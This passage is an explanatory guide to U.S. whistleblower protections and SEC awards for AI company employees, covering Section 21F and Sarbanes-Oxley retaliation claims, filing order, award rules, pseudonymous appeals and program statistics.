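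## After filing: retaliation claims and the award

Once a manager has guessed who went to the SEC, the whistleblower has to rely on the law against retaliation. Two federal laws matter most. Section 21F offers double back pay but covers only people who reported to the SEC. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 also covers people who complained only to their boss, but mainly at companies that have to file public reports.

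### Why the SEC report has to come first

Paul Somers, a vice president at the property company Digital Realty, said it fired him soon after he told senior managers about suspected securities violations. He hadn't told the SEC. In *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that he couldn't sue under Section 21F, because Congress had defined a whistleblower as someone who gives information to the SEC.

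The SEC rewrote Rule 21F-2 in 2020 to match the decision. To sue for retaliation, people must have reasonably believed that their information concerned a possible violation, and must have given it to the SEC in writing before the employer retaliated. A phone call to an investigator isn't enough. They don't have to meet the conditions for an award, though, so an engineer who emailed an investigator but missed the 30-day deadline for Form TCR can still be protected.

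Suppose a tester at a private AI company objects to a false statement to investors on March 1, and her lawyer files a tip on April 1. She can sue under Section 21F if the company fires her on May 1, but not if it fires her on March 15, even if she files a tip afterwards.

An anonymous whistleblower with a lawyer can easily prove when they reported to the SEC, because the lawyer has the signed form and the SEC's submission number. Someone who sent an unsigned tip without a lawyer would have to convince a court that they wrote it.

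### What a listing changes for AI staff

Sarbanes-Oxley protects employees who report suspected fraud on investors or breaches of SEC rules to a supervisor, a federal agency or Congress. It applies to companies that have shares registered with the SEC or must file public reports, and to the subsidiaries in their consolidated accounts. Anthropic's staff have had this protection since the company listed in November 2026, and staff of xAI and Google DeepMind have it through their parent companies, SpaceX and Alphabet. But courts have generally limited both federal laws to people who work in the United States.

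The Sarbanes-Oxley Act's protection against retaliation doesn't yet cover OpenAI's staff, because a confidential draft filing doesn't register a company's shares. In *Lawson v. FMR* (2014), the Supreme Court extended the Act to employees of private contractors that serve public companies, but that case concerned advisers to mutual funds. An OpenAI employee complaining about what OpenAI told its own investors would have trouble relying on that decision.

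The wording of an internal complaint matters even at a listed company. Sarbanes-Oxley probably doesn't cover a complaint that says only "This test result is alarming," because that raises a safety concern rather than reporting possible fraud, as "We told investors the model passed, and it failed" would.

State law fills part of the gap for private companies. Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code protects employees who report suspected lawbreaking to a government agency or a supervisor, whether or not the company is listed. It also bars retaliation based on an employer's belief that an employee has made such a report or may make one.

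Someone at a private company has the strongest federal protection if they file with the SEC before objecting internally, and nothing above gives them a good reason to object first. But an objection made shortly before the SEC's first letter can identify the source, as it did at Halliburton.

Telling a journalist is much riskier. The Ninth Circuit held in 2011 that Sarbanes-Oxley does not protect leaks to the press, according to RCFP's *Whistleblowers not protected for leaks to the media*. In August 2025, a federal judge in Illinois held that federal and state law did not protect a former UL employee's disclosure of confidential company information to the media, according to Arnold & Porter's *Whistleblowing and the Media* (2025). UL, a safety testing company, had sued him for breaking his confidentiality agreements.

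### Proving that the employer knew

Anonymous whistleblowers who claim retaliation have to show that the employer punished them for reporting. This is hard because they took care to keep the employer from knowing they had reported, so the employer's obvious defense is that it didn't know.

An employee can have a retaliation claim under Sarbanes-Oxley even if the employer only suspected them of doing something the Act protects. The Labor Department's regulation, 29 CFR 1980.104, covers an employer that "knew or suspected" this. The protected act need only have contributed to the employer's decision, and the Supreme Court held in *Murray v. UBS Securities* (2024) that the employee doesn't have to prove the employer meant to retaliate.

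That regulation doesn't govern claims under Section 21F, which go directly to court instead of through the Labor Department. Section 21F forbids retaliation "because of" a report to the SEC, and no appeals court seems to have decided whether this covers an employer that only suspects someone of reporting. There is a good argument that it does when the suspicion is correct, since an employer that fires someone for that reason has acted because of the report. The Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court in the Midwest, accepted similar reasoning in *Reich v. Hoy Shoe* (1994), where an employer suspected a worker of complaining to the federal workplace safety agency. The opposite result would also be odd, because Congress would have invited people to report anonymously and then left them without a remedy when the employer guessed right.

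An employer could reply that Congress wrote a lower standard of proof into Sarbanes-Oxley but not into Section 21F, and that the Supreme Court read Section 21F strictly against Somers. That is a fair point about how much proof a court will require, but a less persuasive reason to ignore suspicion altogether.

The Supreme Court described another way around the problem in *Digital Realty*. Section 21F also forbids retaliation for disclosures that Sarbanes-Oxley protects, including complaints to a supervisor. A person who has secretly reported to the SEC and openly complained at work can therefore sue if they are fired for the complaint, even if the employer didn't know about the SEC report. This is a large advantage for staff of listed AI companies. The argument is much weaker at OpenAI, because Sarbanes-Oxley doesn't protect the internal complaint.

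A colleague whom the employer wrongly suspects of going to the SEC is in a worse position than the actual whistleblower. Suppose a private company fires both objectors who opened the memo about the failed test, and only one of them had gone to the SEC. The other never became a whistleblower under Section 21F and would need state law. At a listed company, that colleague could use Sarbanes-Oxley if the company fired them for objecting.

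Employees rarely have direct evidence of what a manager suspected. Useful evidence includes an email that names a suspect, a manager asking the employee whether they went to the SEC, or a sudden bad review in the week the SEC's letter arrived. If the employer already treats the whistleblower as the source, the whistleblower can also have a lawyer tell the company about the SEC report. The company then can't say it didn't know, but the whistleblower has confirmed a guess it might never have been able to prove.

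### Comparing the two claims

| | Section 21F | Sarbanes-Oxley |
|---|---|---|
| Who can use it | People at public or private companies who told the SEC in writing before the retaliation | Mainly staff of companies with public reporting duties, including those who complained only internally |
| Where it starts | Federal court | The Labor Department, with the option of moving to federal court if there is no final decision after 180 days |
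| Deadline | Six years from the retaliation or three years from learning the key facts, and never more than ten years | 180 days from the retaliation or from learning of it |
| Lost pay | Double, with interest | Once, with interest |
| Other remedies | The job back and legal costs | The job back, legal costs and compensation for harm such as distress |
| Effect of an arbitration agreement | The employer can usually enforce it | The employer can't enforce one signed before the dispute |

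The short deadline is easy to miss. An employee fired by a listed company on March 1 has until August 28 to complain to the Labor Department. Someone who knows at once why they lost their job should plan on three years for the longer deadline, although it appears to allow more. An employee who qualifies under both laws can use both.

If the employee lost $400,000 in pay, Section 21F would give them $800,000 plus interest, and Sarbanes-Oxley would give them $400,000 plus interest and compensation for distress. Section 21F doesn't specify whether lost shares count as back pay that a court must double. AI staff receive much of their pay in equity, so the answer could change their award by more than their salary.

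A retaliation claim reveals the employee's name to the employer, which can't respond without knowing who is accusing it. Court filings are also public, and judges don't readily allow pseudonyms. In June 2026 the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, refused to let an accountant use a pseudonym in his suit against the audit regulator, according to King & Spalding's *D.C. Circuit Affirms Denial of Pseudonymity in Constitutional Challenge* (2026). The court weighed five factors, including whether he merely wanted to avoid annoyance and criticism.

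By that stage the former employer has usually formed its opinion of the whistleblower, so the main drawback of suing is that future employers can find the case. Arbitration normally keeps a dispute out of public court records, which may suit someone who wants to keep working in a small industry. A lawyer can also try to settle before filing anything, though Rule 21F-17(a) applies to the settlement too.

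### Claiming the award

A whistleblower has to apply for an award. When a case produces more than $1 million in sanctions, the SEC posts a Notice of Covered Action on its website, and anyone who thinks their tip led to the case can claim on Form WB-APP, which the SEC must receive within 90 days. If it posts a notice on January 10, the form has to arrive by April 10 in most years. The lawyer should watch the list for the company's name and its executives' names, because an investigation of one can end in a case against the other.

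Orders in the same case count together. If a company agrees to pay $700,000 and one of its executives later has to pay $400,000 in the same action, the total is $1.1 million and the case qualifies.

An anonymous client has to give their name on Form WB-APP when they apply for an award, before they know whether they will get one. The statute requires disclosure only before payment, but Rule 21F-10 requires it with the application. The SEC verifies the client's identity before it pays. In fiscal 2025, the SEC denied awards to 275 people and granted them to 48, so about 85% of those who got a final decision received nothing. Many of the failed claims were probably weak, since people can apply without having contributed to the case, and the SEC barred five claimants from the program that year for repeated frivolous claims. A client whose lawyer discussed the evidence with investigators for two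 years has much better prospects than the average applicant.

The amount depends on what the SEC collects, while the $1 million threshold depends on what it was awarded:

| Result of the SEC's case | Award |
|---|---|
| $148,000 in sanctions, as in the Foot Locker case | Nothing |
| Exactly $1 million in sanctions | Nothing |
| $5 million in sanctions, all collected | $500,000 to $1.5 million |
| $5 million in sanctions, $1 million collected | $100,000 to $300,000 |
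| $5 million in sanctions, nothing collected | Nothing, unless the SEC collects some later |

The outcome in the last row can happen. In one case in fiscal 2025, a whistleblower saved investigators a lot of time and won an award, but the SEC paid nothing because it had collected nothing. Collecting nothing is more likely with a failed start-up than with a large AI company.

Colleagues who file together share one award, so two people with equal shares of a $1.5 million award would each get $750,000 before their lawyer's fee.

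Since December 2020, the SEC has presumed that a whistleblower should get the full 30% if that would come to no more than $5 million. This covers cases in which the agency expects to collect up to about $16.7 million, and the presumed award in the $5 million case is $1.5 million. The presumption doesn't apply to people who took part in the misconduct, delayed unreasonably or interfered with the company's internal reporting system. In fiscal 2025, the SEC reduced eight awards for delay and four because the whistleblower took part in the misconduct or profited from it. It can also award less than 30% if the whistleblower gave only limited help, so refusing most follow-up questions could cost an anonymous client up to two-thirds of the award.

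SEC staff don't assess award claims until all appeals in the underlying case are over, which can take years. They then send a preliminary determination, which the client can contest in writing before the Commission makes its final decision.

### Telling a manager or a journalist first

A whistleblower can lose an award by reporting to their company before reporting to the SEC. In *Jane Doe v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (D.C. Circuit, 2026), a woman complained internally, and her company passed her allegations to the government. The SEC investigated and won a penalty. She sent her information to the SEC only after that, and the court upheld the agency's refusal to pay her.

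She could have kept her claim by giving the SEC the same information within 120 days of her internal complaint. An ordinary employee who complains to compliance on March 1 should file with the SEC by June 29. This deadline is easy to confuse with the 120 days that auditors and compliance staff normally have to wait before they can use what they learned at work.

A whistleblower who talks to the press first can lose an award in two ways. First, the SEC may contact them before they file. The statute rewards only people who provide information "voluntarily", which under the SEC's rules means before the agency, Congress or certain other authorities ask for it. Judge Judith Rogers (2026), in *John Doe v. Securities and Exchange Commission*, described a man whose disclosures to the media led the agency to open a successful case against a large company. A congressional committee asked him for an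 interview a few days after the disclosure, and SEC staff approached him some months later. He filed Form TCR more than 11 months after the SEC's first contact.

The D.C. Circuit upheld the denial in April 2026. It rejected Doe's argument that the SEC was punishing him for speaking to the press, because he could have told the agency first or told both at once. But Doe had also asked the SEC to exempt him from the rule, citing earlier cases in which it had made exceptions. The agency had refused in a footnote that restated its general policy, and the court ordered it to reconsider the request and explain its decision. The Supreme Court's *No. 26A292* (2026) records that Doe then obtained an extension until November 20, 2026, to ask the Supreme Court to review the rest of the D.C. Circuit's decision.

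This rule matters in a small team even if nobody talks to a journalist. Once the SEC asks a tester about the failed test, that tester can no longer file a voluntary tip on the subject. A colleague who filed anonymously the week before keeps their claim to an award, even if the SEC later questions them without knowing they are the source.

The other danger is that the later filing may add nothing. Law360's *DC Circ. Upholds SEC Denial Of Whistleblower Award* reports that in September 2026 the D.C. Circuit upheld the SEC's denial of an award to a man who had told a journalist about a possible foreign bribery scheme. He did not give the SEC the same information until its investigation was well under way. The majority in the 2-to-1 decision held that his later submission had not contributed to the case, according to Jones (2026), in *D.C. Circuit Sets Harmful Precedent for Media-First Whistleblowers*.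 By her account, the journalist helped bring the evidence to investigators, and an SEC official urged the journalist to tell the man to file a complaint. Jones criticizes the ruling, and she lost her own whistleblower case in Florida.

The September reasoning goes further than the April reasoning. A person the SEC never contacts can meet the requirement to come forward voluntarily but may still lose the award because investigators already had all the information in the tip.

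Critics think these results defeat the purpose of the program. Schepis (2025) argues that the SEC undermines the broad goals of the 2010 law by denying awards to people who go to the media first, while encouraging internal reports that can harm whistleblowers and the agency's own investigations. Kohn, who represented the man in the April case, told Whistleblower Network News that the September decision would discourage people from going to the media. The SEC's position makes some sense, because Congress wanted tips to reach the agency early and an investigator can't question an unnamed source in a newspaper. But it is harder to defend when the case would not have existed without the whistleblower.

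The question remains open outside Washington. The Eleventh Circuit, which covers Florida, Georgia and Alabama, is considering a similar appeal, and the National Whistleblower Center's *The Importance of NWC’s Amicus Brief in Doe v. SEC* supports the whistleblowers in that case. Until courts or the SEC change the rule, an AI company employee who wants both press coverage and a possible award should speak to a reporter only after a lawyer has filed the tip.

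### Appealing without a name

A whistleblower has 30 days to appeal a final decision to a federal appeals court. They can challenge a denial, but not the amount if it falls between 10% and 30%. The court decides questions of law for itself and accepts the SEC's findings of fact if substantial evidence supports them. It usually won't hear an argument the whistleblower didn't make to the SEC first. Both the woman who reported internally and the man in the April case lost arguments that way, so the response to the preliminary determination should include every objection, even one the SEC has rejected before.

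These appeals can go ahead under a pseudonym, so many are titled *Doe v. SEC*. Courts may also seal documents. Before the April decision, the public record left out the company's name and the SEC's enforcement action, according to Courthouse News' *DC Circuit probes whistleblower bid for SEC award* (2025). When the D.C. Circuit issued that decision, *John Doe v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (2026), the public could see only the case number, the judges' names and a notice that the opinion was under seal. The court released a public version two weeks later. It filed another opinion under seal on September 1, probably in the bribery case.

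However, a pseudonym doesn't hide other facts that could identify the claimant. Quimbee's *Doe v. Securities and Exchange Commission* summarizes a 2024 decision about a claimant, a Florida lawyer who worked in-house for a company with a single owner and learned that an outsider had misappropriated money from a securities offering. His former colleagues could probably identify him from those details. A tester from a team of eight would have the same problem if the court described the failed test, so a whistleblower's lawyer should ask the court to remove such facts as well as the name.

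### How the program stands

The SEC received roughly 27,000 tips in fiscal 2025, or about 560 for every award recipient. Two people sent about 12,000 of those tips. Excluding their tips gives a less discouraging ratio of about 310 for every recipient.

| Fiscal year | SEC enforcement actions | People who won awards | Total awarded | Average per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 583 | 47 | $255 million | $5.4 million |
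| 2025 | 456 | 48 | $60 million | $1.3 million |
| 2026 | 348 | 65 | $158 million | $2.4 million |

The award figures for 2024 are from the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2024* (2024), and those for 2026 are from Smoak, who summarizes the report the agency issued on November 16. The enforcement figures are from WilmerHale. The averages are a poor guide to what a typical recipient gets, because a few very large awards can raise them substantially.

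Awards also come unevenly within a year, so a single quarter can give a misleading picture of the program. The SEC denied all 24 claims it decided in the first quarter of fiscal 2026, according to Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Denies All Whistleblower Awards in First Quarter of 2026*. Smoak (2026) reports in *SEC Continues Flood of Whistleblower Awards* that the agency then issued 14 award orders between September 22 and 30.

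The 40% fall in enforcement actions since 2024 is the more serious problem for someone filing now. Awards come months or years after cases, so the 2026 payments largely reward tips about older cases. The SEC is now bringing fewer cases that could lead to later awards. Its leaders say they want the enforcement staff to do more, with fraud as a priority. WilmerHale expects the agency's new AI tools to lead to more frequent and more targeted document requests. That could help turn a good tip into a case, but a more targeted request can also make the source easier to identify.

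The SEC has published little about how anonymous whistleblowers fare. Almost a quarter of award recipients first reported without giving the SEC their names, according to the 2016 figure that Stock and Zuckerman cite, which still seems to be the latest official one. If that share still held, about 16 of the 65 people who won awards in fiscal 2026 would have done so.
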